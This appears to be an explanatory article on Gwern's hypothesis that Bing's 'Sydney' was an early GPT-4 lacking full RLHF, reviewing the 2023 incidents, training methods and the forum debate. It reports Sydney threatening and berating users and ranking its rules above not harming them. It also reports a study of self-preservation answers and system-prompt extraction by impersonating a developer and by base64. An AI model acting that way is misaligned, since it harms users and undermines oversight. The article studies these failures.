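# Gwern's hypothesis that Bing's Sydney was an early GPT-4 without full RLHF

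## Bing Chat in February 2023 and how chatbots were trained

Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine in February 2023. It ran on a large language model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Within about a week of the launch, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot had insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them. It sometimes gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for Bing's chat mode, and people also came to use that name for the chatbot's erratic persona.

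On LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, the writer Gwern Branwen offered an explanation for Sydney's behavior. Gwern suggested that Microsoft had rushed out an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without the training from human feedback that had shaped ChatGPT. Judging that idea requires knowing how Sydney behaved and what the different kinds of training do to a model.

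### The launch

Microsoft opened the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to let in millions of people over the following weeks. By then, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as Mollman (2023) noted in Fortune. ChatGPT had been public only since the end of November 2022.

Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed little about the model. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) called it a "next-generation OpenAI large language model", more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. The announcement also introduced the name Prometheus for Microsoft's own techniques for working with the model, though in practice the name came to mean the OpenAI model and Bing search together. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke on stage of "next-generation models specific to search" without using the term GPT-4. The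 next day, Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* described Microsoft as "coy" on the point and guessed that the model might be GPT-4. Five weeks later, Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model* reported Microsoft's confirmation that it was.

Neither company explained at the launch how the model had been trained to hold a conversation. Microsoft described safeguards against misinformation and harmful content in general terms. The closest the announcement came to describing the training was to say that the new model took "key learnings and advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5", the latter being the model behind ChatGPT. That could mean that OpenAI had trained it with ChatGPT's methods or on some of ChatGPT's data, or it may only be marketing language for saying that the new product was better than the old one.

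### What users met

The first case to attract wide attention began with a leak. A chatbot's model receives a prompt, a text that includes the conversation so far and usually instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. On 9 February the software developer Simon Willison posted an extract from what looked like Bing's instructions. A user named Kevin Liu had got the chatbot to reveal them. One rule in the extract was that Sydney "does not disclose the internal alias" (Willison, 2023). Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, obtained much the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer and posted it on Twitter.

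Five days later von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him. The reply listed his public details correctly and then described him as "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, includes a different reply, given when von Hagen asked whether protecting its rules from him or not harming him mattered more. Bing searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its answer mentioned his tweet about the rules. The answer also said "My rules are more important than not harming you" and ended with a smiley after threatening to report him to the authorities.

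Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected this and about ten other cases in a LessWrong post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). He could not be certain that every screenshot was genuine, but he thought they most likely all were, because they showed the same failures and the same marks of machine-written text, such as repetition, which a human forger would find hard to imitate. The argument is reasonable, but it does not establish how many uneventful conversations there were for each striking one.

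In the best known of Hubinger's examples, a Reddit user asked Bing where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not yet out, since its release date was 16 December 2022, but also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing wrongly insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. In the text that Willison reproduced, Bing's replies then went from confident to aggrieved. It told the user "You are wasting my time and yours", and later "You have not been a good user". Its last message demanded that the user admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start again "with a better attitude", and the interface showed buttons for the first two options.

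In another example, a user asked Bing to translate a passage from Russian. Bing found the page the passage came from, which was apparently about Bing itself, refused to translate it, and protested that it was not sick or violent. This description comes from *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of the week's events, which goes through Hubinger's list case by case. Mowshowitz also noted that the users were not always innocent. In one conversation where Bing called its user a rude liar, the user had in fact been lying and claiming to have superpowers.

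Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing for two hours on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) admitted to pushing the chatbot out of its comfort zone. He brought up Carl Jung's notion of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that a person hides, and invited Bing to speak for its own shadow self without a filter. Bing wrote "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive", among other things. These lines are weak evidence of anything, since Roose had more or less asked for them and Bing prefaced them with a reminder that "this is not the real me". When the answers turned to engineering a virus or stealing nuclear codes, a safety filter removed the message from the screen.

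Bing's behavior in the second hour is harder to attribute to Roose's questions. It told him that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose thought this came out of nowhere, though Mowshowitz noted from the transcript that Roose had just asked for a secret it had never told anyone. But Roose hadn't asked for what followed. He said he was happily married, and Sydney contradicted him. He tried to change the subject, and it returned to love. Finally he asked for help buying a rake, and it gave him a sensible list of considerations with links, then declared its love again.

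### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

Microsoft published its account of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, on the night of Wednesday 15 February, according to GeekWire. The testers came from over 169 countries, and 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. Problems arose in long sessions "of 15 or more questions", and Microsoft believed there were two causes. A very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to reflect the user's tone, which could produce a style Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

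Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Roose much the same thing that day. He said he did not know why Bing had declared its love, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. In general, he said, a model gets further from reality when a user teases it "down a hallucinatory path".

Roose's two-hour conversation fits this account reasonably well, but the other cases fit it less well. Bing's threatening answer to von Hagen began "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked rules reserved for the start of a conversation, so it was probably the first reply of the session. Willison quoted only highlights of the *Avatar* conversation, but they include a dozen messages from the user, and Bing was complaining of wasted time by the eighth. Bing was not reflecting the user's tone either, since the user was patient throughout and at one point insisted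 that their intentions were good. Long sessions may well have made Bing's behavior worse, but they cannot be the whole explanation.

On Friday 17 February, in a second post under the same title, Microsoft nevertheless capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the model no longer read the earlier conversation. Microsoft estimated that the vast majority of people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Bing also became unwilling to talk about itself. Mowshowitz expected the cap to prevent the strangest conversations but also to somewhat hinder people doing real research with the tool.

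On Tuesday 21 February, Microsoft raised the session limit from 5 turns to 6 and the daily limit to 60 (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February and soon afterwards to 120, with 10 turns per session, according to Digital Trends. By 1 June, the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. The limits shortened conversations but did not change the model's underlying dispositions, which came from its training.

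### From next-word prediction to a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot gets the year wrong and its user angrily replies, "No. It's 2023. Look at a calendar." How the chatbot responds depends on which stages of training the model has been through.

In the first stage of training, developers show the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and have it guess the next word "a mind-bending number of times", as the blog Cold Takes put it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to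 reduce the penalty. A model that has had only this training is called a *base model*.

The penalty does not depend on politeness, and it depends on truth only so far as truth helps to predict the text. Given the angry correction, a base model in effect estimates what kind of document it is continuing. An apology is likely if the conversation looks like a customer service log, and a retort is likely if it looks like a quarrel on a forum. The model may also write the user's next message, because it has not been trained to write only one side of the conversation.

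Training on this scale takes a long time, and engineers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model or train it further without the data or software that produced it. One company can therefore give another a capable model without sharing most of what it knows about controlling the model's behavior.

*Supervised finetuning* comes next. The developers collect example dialogues, often written by people for the purpose, and continue training the model on them with the same kind of penalty as before. In some examples, a user corrects a mistake, and the assistant concedes it and gives the right answer. The model learns to imitate these examples, so an apology becomes much more probable after our angry message.

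Training on the apology also makes the retort less probable, but only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to one. This kind of training only gives the model texts to copy, so it never produces a retort and receives a penalty for it. People who write example dialogues will also rarely think to include an assistant that has already insisted on the wrong year five times, accused the user's phone of having a virus, and must now reply to a sixth correction. The model has to extrapolate to that situation from the examples and from everything it learned as a base model, including that arguments often continue.

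*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, starts with developers having the finetuned model write several answers to a message such as the angry correction. In one answer, the model might apologise and look up the film times. In another, it might politely insist that the year is 2022, and in a third, it might tell the user to stop wasting its time. People then compare the answers and record which they prefer.

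Paying people to judge every answer that a model produces in training would be too expensive, so the developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers in the judges' place. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the reward model in effect predicts that a person would prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

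During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers commonly lower the score if the model moves too far from its finetuned version, since it might otherwise find odd texts that the reward model overrates. If the model answers the angry correction with a retort, the retort scores badly and the training directly lowers its probability. The same can happen to a retort late in a long quarrel, provided that the developers included long quarrels in the training conversations. TIME compared the method to training a dog with treats and scoldings, which is fair, except that the rewards come mostly from a machine's estimate of what a person would have rewarded.

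(Usage varies. Many practitioners call both of the later stages "finetuning", and when Hubinger wrote of his surprise at "how bad the fine-tuning" of Bing appeared to be, he did not specify which he meant.)

### The contrast with ChatGPT

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and ChatGPT rarely threatened anybody who had not set out to make it do so. It had its failures. It invented facts, and users had found prompts such as "Do Anything Now" that got round its restrictions and drew out violent or explicit text, but those took deliberate effort. All Bing had needed was a question about cinema times. Willison remarked that in two and a half months ChatGPT had produced nothing like the range of bizarre screenshots that Bing had produced in a few days. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that, given OpenAI's decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic outputs,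 it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed those guardrails. (That Microsoft had removed any was Narayanan's inference.)

Selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the screenshots of Bing Chat and those of ChatGPT. People post the alarming conversations, so screenshots are a poor measure of how often such conversations happen. But this bias applied to both chatbots, and ChatGPT had been open to the general public for longer, while Bing Chat was still admitting people from a waiting list.

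The two systems differed in several ways. Bing's model was newer and more powerful, had different instructions, and could read current search results, including what people were writing about Sydney. Its training may also have been different, but Microsoft's launch announcement and its account of the first week gave outsiders almost no information about that.

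## Gwern's argument of February 2023 and its rivals

Gwern posted the hypothesis at 02:06 UTC on 17 February 2023, as a comment under Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Hubinger's examples posed a puzzle: if RLHF had made ChatGPT so docile, how could the same method have produced Sydney? Gwern's answer was that nobody had applied it to Sydney. The comment made five claims, any of which could be true without the others:

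1. Bing's model belonged to the GPT-4 generation.
2. It had not been through RLHF.
3. Microsoft had instead finetuned it on sample dialogues, perhaps including data from its older chatbots.
4. Microsoft took this route because it was in a hurry.
5. Live search results fed Sydney's own publicity back to the model.

Gwern had not used Bing Chat, and argued from other people's screenshots, company statements, rumours and a knowledge of how earlier GPT models behaved.

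Gwern kept adding to the comment, usually marking the additions as edits, so not everything in it today is a prediction. The central claims date from February, however. A summary Willison posted on 19 February already describes a model that Microsoft licensed before the RLHF stage and rushed out to beat Google. After Microsoft named the model in March, Gwern added that "a non-RLHFed GPT-4 has now been confirmed", although Microsoft had confirmed only that the model was GPT-4. In another edit from that time, Gwern softened "no RLHF" to "little or no" and proposed that OpenAI had given Microsoft a snapshot of GPT-4 from partway through its training.

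### Signs of GPT-4

Besides Microsoft's coyness about the model, Gwern pointed to growing rumours of GPT-4's release. Sydney also did some things much better than ChatGPT and, by users' accounts, answered faster. Larger models are usually slower, but persistent rumours described GPT-4 as sparse, meaning it used only part of its network for each token, which would make it faster than its size suggested. Gwern conceded that Microsoft might simply have given Bing more hardware.

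Many other people had the same suspicion. On Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, the market on the question stayed around 50–60%, according to *Chat GPT-4 is already here!! Who could have seen that coming*, a LessWrong post by a member of Manifold's staff.

Gwern also wavered after an anonymous informant said that the model was not GPT-4, writing in a reply that it was probably best to assume it was a GPT-3 with substantially more training. Gwern thought this made little difference, except that a GPT-4 was less likely to have had RLHF or to be a copy of ChatGPT. Microsoft's confirmation in March that the model was GPT-4 therefore gave the claim about RLHF a little support.

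### Signs of missing RLHF

The best behavioral evidence was Sydney's occasional repetition loops, not its hostility. Base models are prone to such loops because once a phrase has appeared several times, the most likely continuation is often the same phrase again. Human judges presumably dislike such text, so RLHF penalises it, and Gwern had never seen ChatGPT fall into a loop.

Sydney's poetry was another sign. ChatGPT wrote rhyming poems and generally refused to write any other kind. Sydney also rhymed by default, but with more variety, and it would at least try unrhymed verse when asked. A company might deliberately give its chatbot a prickly character, but it has no reason to train one to repeat itself and is unlikely to have thought about unrhymed verse. Sydney's repetition and poetry are therefore better evidence of how it was trained than its threats are.

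They are not conclusive. Another commenter in the same thread noticed that Bing repeated itself in a peculiar way, writing the same opening again and again with a small variation after it. This did not look like the failures of other RLHF models, which fits Gwern's hypothesis, but the commenter took it as a hint of an unusual architecture with search built in.

Gwern's remaining evidence concerned OpenAI and Microsoft, allies who shared as little as possible. Microsoft seemed to run OpenAI's models on its own machines, and it had licensed GPT-3's source code but, as far as Gwern knew, had not received the checkpoints or the training data. OpenAI was unlikely to give away what Gwern called the "crown jewels", its years of user feedback and the data it had paid freelancers to produce. Microsoft would then have had to build its own RLHF system in very little time, since Bing Chat came out only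 ten weeks after ChatGPT. Gwern noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described seeing Prometheus in the summer of 2022, which might stretch the schedule to six months. That was still short compared with the time spent by OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, which had been working on learning from human preferences since 2016 or 2017.

Finetuning needs only a set of good texts and the training code a company already has, while RLHF adds a second model, many delicate settings and a process that can become unstable. Gwern argued that an engineer with two months to deliver a chatbot to millions of people would be crazy to choose RLHF.

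This argument gives good reasons to think that Microsoft did not carry out RLHF itself, but OpenAI could have done so and delivered the finished checkpoint without revealing any of the feedback data. Gwern also had to assume that OpenAI had handed over a less finished model, and in February the only support for that was Sydney's behavior and the generally cool relations between the companies.

The claim about old chatbot data was even more speculative. Gwern thought that Sydney's emoji and "teen-girl-like manipulation" sounded like casual online chat, and pointed out in a later reply that Microsoft had been building chatbots for years, the best known being Xiaoice, which young people in China used heavily for small talk. A team with large collections of such dialogue might well train a new model on them. Nobody in the thread had direct evidence that Microsoft did, and the internet text used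 to train a base model already includes plenty of emoji and sulking.

### Compounding error

Gwern also appealed to a known weakness of training by imitation. Supervised learning normally assumes that the cases a system encounters in use resemble those in its training. Ross and Bagnell pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that this assumption fails when the system's own actions determine what it encounters next. For a car trained to steer on recordings of a good driver, the training data includes few examples of a car half off the road. If the car drifts there, it is more likely to err again, and its next error takes it further from its training examples. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

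Each turn in a conversation becomes part of the model's input for the next one. Suppose that a polite chatbot has a 1% chance of turning hostile on any turn, and that it then stays hostile. The chance that turn *t* is hostile is 1 − 0.99^*t*. The expected number of hostile turns is then about 0.15 in a 5-turn conversation and 1.15 in a 15-turn one, a nearly eightfold increase for three times the length. If the chatbot instead recovers immediately after each hostile turn, the expected numbers are 0.05 and 0.15, which is only a threefold increase.

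With or without recovery, a 15-turn conversation has about a 14% chance of going wrong. If it does, it contains about eight bad turns on average without recovery and about one with it. This corresponds to the contrast Gwern drew between Sydney, whose errors grew ever wilder, and ChatGPT, which tended to "snap out of it". The lack of recovery also explains why a limit on turns would help, though Gwern called such limits "a crude hack". Without recovery, three separate 5-turn conversations contain about 0.44 bad turns in total on average, compared with 1.15 in a single 15-turn conversation.

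RLHF can reduce the problem because the model practises on its own answers, but other remedies are possible. Ross and Bagnell proposed having the learner act during training, over several rounds of interaction. DAgger, a later method from which Gwern took the phrase "the DAgger problem", has an expert supply the right action in the situations the learner reaches. For a chatbot, people could write good replies to follow its worst ones.

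Imitation does not have to degrade in this way. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reexamined the theory for learners trained with the logarithmic penalty, as language models are. They assumed that the learner can represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly and applies the same weights at every step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the total loss grows at most in proportion to the task's length, not to its square. If the possible loss over the whole task has a fixed ceiling, the guarantee does not worsen with length. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed. In a simplified test of language generation, performance was also largely independent of length, though Foster and colleagues called those results "more nuanced".

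People who write sample dialogues don't always give the same reply to the same message, and when demonstrators vary like this, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. The exception, roughly, is when a single bad step does limited damage because the demonstrator could recover from it. That may well hold for conversation, since a polite person who took over from a quarrelling chatbot could apologise at once.

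The theory also assumes that the learner will face the same environment as the demonstrator. A chatbot's environment includes its users, and some of Bing's first users were trying to break it. Sydney's drift may therefore have come from training on too few dialogues, or on dialogues with unusually agreeable users, so it does not show that imitation was bound to fail. A model whose RLHF training used only short, friendly conversations might drift too.

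### Sydney reads about Sydney

Gwern called live search a "wild card". Earlier chatbots had either learned from a fixed collection of text or been kept secret, so they never came across reports about themselves. Bing could find a popular tweet about Sydney within hours. If a user asked about Sydney, search results describing a chatbot that threatened people went into the prompt. A model that continues text in keeping with its prompt would then be more likely to produce similar threats. Users would post the new conversation, and later searches could find it.

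The experience of Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, fits this well. He couldn't reproduce the alarming conversations with the same prompts, but he succeeded when he asked Bing about Marvin von Hagen, who had published its rules. This is only one case, and Thompson suspected that Bing might be changing from day to day. In an edit, Gwern warned that Bing had begun retrieving comments from the LessWrong discussion, so its answers after 16 February were no longer a clean test of anything said there.

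The loop can explain how Sydney's character spread and hardened, but not where it came from. A search for *Avatar* showings should not return articles about a menacing chatbot. Users also appear to have posted hostile exchanges from Microsoft's trials in November 2022, before there was any publicity to retrieve. The loop could have operated whether or not the model had been through RLHF.

### The hidden prompt

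One commenter thought that Bing's instructions clearly accounted for some of its odd phrases, such as calling its rules "confidential and permanent", and might also account for its aggression, because they told the model to resist manipulation. The extract of the instructions that Willison published does contain that phrase. But it tells Sydney only to decline requests to reveal or change the rules, not to threaten the person who asks, and it has no bearing on a quarrel about what year it is.

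Commenters in the thread then argued over whether the leaked prompt was real. Gwern first called the leaks fake, and later only partly fake. Gwern argued that Sydney had picked up its name, and a particular date in 2022, from finetuning on dialogues that included an experimental prompt, and that when users asked for its instructions, it recalled scraps of that prompt and invented the rest. Gwern noted that longer versions of the leak described commands for deleting or updating the model's knowledge, which no such model had. They also lacked the worked examples that a Microsoft manager said the real prompt would contain.

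Another commenter, who had extracted the text many times without Bing searching the web, did not accept this "for a second". The commenter pointed out that the text had changed when Microsoft updated Bing a few days earlier, whereas memories from finetuning would have stayed the same. The commenter also found an example conversation with somebody called "Human A", and extracted it word for word by having Bing write it in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Gwern conceded that the leaks were not "100% fake", but maintained that they were neither complete nor wholly accurate and so proved nothing on their own.

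Microsoft's statements support the other commenter. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reports that the company told The Verge the leaks did contain its rules and the code name. BGR, a technology news site, quotes Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, describing the rules as "part of an evolving list of controls". These statements do not confirm every version in circulation, and Gwern was probably right about the impossible commands. But if the name Sydney was in the prompt all along, the model's knowledge of it is no longer evidence of finetuning.

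### A smaller model with good search results

One commenter suspected that Bing used a smaller model, because running a very large one for every search is expensive. According to the leaked prompt, the model's knowledge ended in 2021, as ChatGPT's did, which suggested GPT-3.5. Gwern replied that a model Nadella had seen by the summer of 2022 must have been trained on text collected before then, so the date did not rule out GPT-4. But Gwern accepted that Microsoft might be using a smaller model from a GPT-4 family, which would explain why Sydney seemed clever but not astonishing.

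Puzzles that need no outside information can separate raw ability from good search results. In one example, a user gave Bing a riddle encoded in base64. It asked for three celebrities whose first names began with a certain letter of the alphabet, the letter's position being the square root of 7, rounded down, plus one. The letter is C, and Bing named Catherine Zeta-Jones, Chris Pratt and Ciara. Gwern asked what one would even search for. Another commenter found that ChatGPT could also solve the riddle, but not reliably. In one attempt it did the arithmetic correctly but misread "celebrities" as "celeries" and offered Celery, Carl and Cathy. Bing's answer is better explained by a stronger model than by a weaker one with a search engine, but it is irrelevant to whether the stronger model had RLHF.

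### A larger model with stubborn faults

Hubinger's own "scary hypothesis" was that threats and similar failures become harder to remove as models grow. He cited a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* had language models write many test questions, then put them to models of different sizes, with different amounts of RLHF. By Gwern's reading, smaller models without RLHF gave the self-preserving answer about 50% of the time, as expected by chance, while those with 22 and 52 billion parameters gave it about 60% of the time. Gwern used the same result to explain why Sydney reacted so badly to people who tried to hack it.

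Up to this point, Hubinger's worry and Gwern's hypothesis are consistent. But as a commenter reminded Gwern, Perez and colleagues also found that models with *more* RLHF expressed more self-preservation, at least when playing an assistant. Gwern replied that Sydney was an assistant too. That is true, so the study supports Gwern's argument about size but fits poorly with the idea that RLHF would have eliminated Sydney's self-preservation.

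Hubinger's and Gwern's hypotheses imply different behavior from a GPT-4 that has been through full RLHF. It should still threaten people fairly readily if size makes the faults hard to remove, but behave much more like ChatGPT if the missing training caused them. Nobody outside the companies could test this until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The same study prompted an objection about *sycophancy*, the tendency to give answers that match the user's stated opinions. Perez and colleagues had found it in all their models of 22 billion parameters or more, and RLHF made little difference. A commenter pointed out that Sydney was presumably larger than that, yet it enthusiastically contradicted its users. The commenter had also tried to repeat the result on OpenAI's models and found sycophancy in some models trained with human feedback but in none of the base models. If that pattern held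 for Bing, Sydney's lack of sycophancy would support Gwern's hypothesis.

Gwern did not claim the study as support. In Gwern's reading, even the largest model without RLHF agreed with the user only 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. Sydney was also reasonably polite until somebody started an argument. Gwern could not tell from partial screenshots whether a chatbot agreed half or three-quarters of the time, and preferred to rely on repetition and other verbal tics. That seems right, and the same caution applies to citing Sydney's rudeness as proof of how it was trained.

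### RLHF that went wrong

The thread's other explanations assumed that Sydney had been trained with RLHF but that the training had gone badly. The developers might not have tried very hard, or they might have used different human judges or given them different instructions. RLHF can also settle on different personas by accident, depending on small events early in training. One commenter wondered whether Microsoft had chosen a different character and made "a bad call with regards to its personality traits". Another possibility was too much RLHF, which can leave a model exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The commenter who suggested this thought Sydney's personality resembled that of other models with the same problem.

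Sydney's repetition loops fit some of these explanations better than others. They count against long, careful RLHF with unusual instructions, since raters looking for a feisty character would still mark down a reply that said the same thing six times. They count less against excessive RLHF, because a flawed reward model might overrate repetitive text, and they hardly count against brief or careless RLHF.

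Gwern ended the original comment by asking whether any of Sydney's behavior *had* to come from reinforcement learning. None of the replies gave a clear example. This is what one would expect if Gwern was right, but an example would have been hard to find even if Gwern was wrong, because supervised finetuning can imitate almost any style of writing. Holden Karnofsky said that his best guess, made with "zero-inside-info", was in line with Gwern's. The screenshots were also largely consistent with careless RLHF. Outsiders could not tell a model with no RLHF from one with hasty RLHF without knowing what Microsoft and OpenAI had done.

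## What Microsoft, OpenAI and reporters have said since

The longest public account of how Microsoft prepared Bing Chat is a talk of about 1,100 words by Sarah Bird, who led the company's engineering work on responsible AI, at the launch event on 7 February 2023. She said Microsoft was "partnering with OpenAI to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". Most of the rest of her talk concerned testing. Her team had the model play a hostile user and hold thousands of conversations with Bing. They then rewrote expert linguists' guidelines for labelling text as instructions for the model, and revised those instructions until its labels largely agreed with the experts'. The model could then grade the conversations automatically, and the engineers could look for gaps and try out fixes.

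Bird never mentioned RLHF, a reward model or people comparing answers. Gwern, who found the talk after posting the hypothesis, thought the omission striking, since RLHF would have been the hardest part of the job. The omission is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because Bird was speaking at a product launch and her "fine-tuning" may have included RLHF. Bird also described OpenAI as helping with the fine-tuning, which fits poorly with Gwern's picture of Microsoft working more or less alone.

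Gwern also inferred from the thousands of test conversations that the model must have lacked RLHF, because ChatGPT's users had needed ingenuity to make it misbehave, whereas Bing's testing had produced violations by the thousand. But Bird said that thousands of "potentially harmful" conversations were held to see how Bing would react, and did not say how often it reacted badly.

Gwern suspected that supervised finetuning of an RLHF-trained model would mostly undo the RLHF, but knew of no case where anyone had tried it. If that is right, OpenAI could have delivered a model with RLHF and Microsoft could have erased much of the RLHF's effect before the launch.

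### What the Bing team wrote

Later in February, Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president for search, wrote that OpenAI had shared its "next generation GPT model" with the company the previous summer. He described the model as much more powerful than GPT-3.5, which suggested it was GPT-4. His account also supported Nadella's recollection of seeing the model that summer. Microsoft had therefore had it for between four and a half and seven and a half months by the launch, which weakens Gwern's argument from lack of time.

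Mikhail Parakhin, a senior manager on the Bing team, answered users' questions on Twitter, and Gwern collected his answers. Parakhin wrote that Bing now ran on "the best model OpenAI has produced to date". This was hard to reconcile with the anonymous tip that had made Gwern less sure Sydney was GPT-4, and Parakhin's account proved more accurate. He also said that the system had to use a cheaper model as often as possible to save capacity. Some of the famous screenshots may therefore show a weaker model's output, which makes it harder to judge Sydney's intelligence or training from them.

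Parakhin gave a more specific explanation of the hostility than Microsoft's official one. He said a tagging fault made the model mix up who had said what in long conversations, so it continued the pattern: "someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". Users could cause this by being rude for several turns, until the model began to predict the user's next message instead of replying to the last one.

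A base model does this, so the explanation gives Gwern's hypothesis some support. It also adds a cause that was not among Gwern's five claims. If the tags were wrong, even a model with thorough RLHF would have received a garbled conversation unlike those in its training.

One exchange is slight evidence against Gwern's hypothesis. A user complained that Bing suffered from "severe mode collapse" when asked for a joke, meaning that it kept producing much the same one. Parakhin replied that only gradual improvement of the model itself would fix this. RLHF often narrows a model's output in this way because it favours whatever the reward model reliably scores well, but supervised finetuning can do it too.

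Parakhin's most disputed post dates from 1 March. Microsoft had just given about 90% of users a switch between three modes, including Creative and Precise, and someone asked what the switch changed. Parakhin answered, "Multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc."

Gwern took this to mean that some models had only been finetuned while others had also had RLHF, and that RLHF might be the big new change. The more natural reading is that the models for every mode had both finetuning and RLHF, with different settings or data. On either reading, Bing was using RLHF three weeks after its launch. Microsoft or OpenAI must have prepared those models quickly or started before the launch, but the post contains no information about the model that users had on 7 February.

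Gwern also noted that Parakhin, who often corrected mistakes about Bing, had never corrected the hypothesis. But Parakhin was a manager at Microsoft, which keeps its training methods private, so he had reasons to stay quiet even if the hypothesis was wrong.

### Microsoft confirms GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The same afternoon Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that users of the Bing preview had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model", as GeekWire reported. That settled the first of Gwern's claims. Parakhin had said that Bing's model could not look at images, which Gwern had counted as minor evidence against GPT-4 because GPT-4 was rumoured to accept them. GPT-4 could accept images, but OpenAI had not yet made that feature public, so Parakhin's statement was consistent with Bing using GPT-4.

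Mehdi's statement does not support the rest of Gwern's edit, which declared the missing RLHF confirmed as well. The word "early" shows that Bing's model came before the version OpenAI released that day, but not how the two differed. Gwern was more careful further down the same comment, writing only that OpenAI had "perhaps" supplied the model before any RLHF.

### OpenAI's dates and versions

According to the technical report and system card (a document about the model's risks) that OpenAI published with GPT-4, the model finished training in August 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had "spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned" (quoted in Morris (2023), *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*). Six months before the release is mid-September, so a copy that reached Microsoft in the summer would have contained little or none of that work.

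This is some of the best documentary support for Gwern's second claim, but it concerns the first copy OpenAI sent. OpenAI could have sent newer ones between the summer and February, and Mehdi said that Bing benefited as OpenAI updated the model.

The system card describes two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had finetuned the early one to follow instructions, and used it to illustrate the risks of a model with minimal safety measures. It trained the launch version further to make it more helpful and less harmful. Neither company has said that Mehdi's "early version" is the early one in the system card. Even if it is, that would not prove Gwern right, because OpenAI had been using RLHF to teach its models to follow instructions since before ChatGPT. Bing's model could have had that kind of RLHF without the later safety training.

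On Gwern's own guess, a snapshot from partway through training, Bing's model would have been cleverer than GPT-3.5 but not as clever as the finished GPT-4. Gwern had three reasons:

- If training ended in August, Microsoft could hardly have seen a finished model in the summer.
- Sydney did not seem as capable as GPT-4's test results.
- GPT-4 looked too expensive for a free search engine, since OpenAI charged developers $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output.

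None of these arguments is strong. August is in the summer, so the dates barely allow for a finished model. A 500-token reply to a 4,000-token prompt would have cost a developer 15 cents, which is a lot for one turn of a free chat. But Microsoft ran the model on its own machines and did not pay the public per-token price, and it was already sending what it could to a cheaper model.

In OpenAI's report, the base model averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams and the RLHF-trained model averaged 74.0%. Missing RLHF would therefore not have made Sydney much less knowledgeable. If Sydney really was less capable than GPT-4, a snapshot from before training finished would explain it. However, Gwern was judging from screenshots, some of which may have come from the cheaper model, and nobody had given Sydney the same exams.

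Another LessWrong commenter, citing Ribas's post, suggested that Microsoft had probably received the finished base model in August and finetuned it separately while OpenAI did its own six months of work. This simpler account explains the timing, Sydney's repetition and the phrase "early version" without supposing that OpenAI interrupted training to hand over a half-trained model. It is the better guess, though Microsoft may still have received a half-trained snapshot.

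In an April 2023 paper on its safety measures for Bing, Microsoft (2023) also described the hidden instructions, which it called the "metaprompt". It said that parts of the metaprompt helped align the system's behavior with the company's principles and users' expectations. So Microsoft was steering Bing partly through written instructions, whatever training the model had received.

### OpenAI's warning

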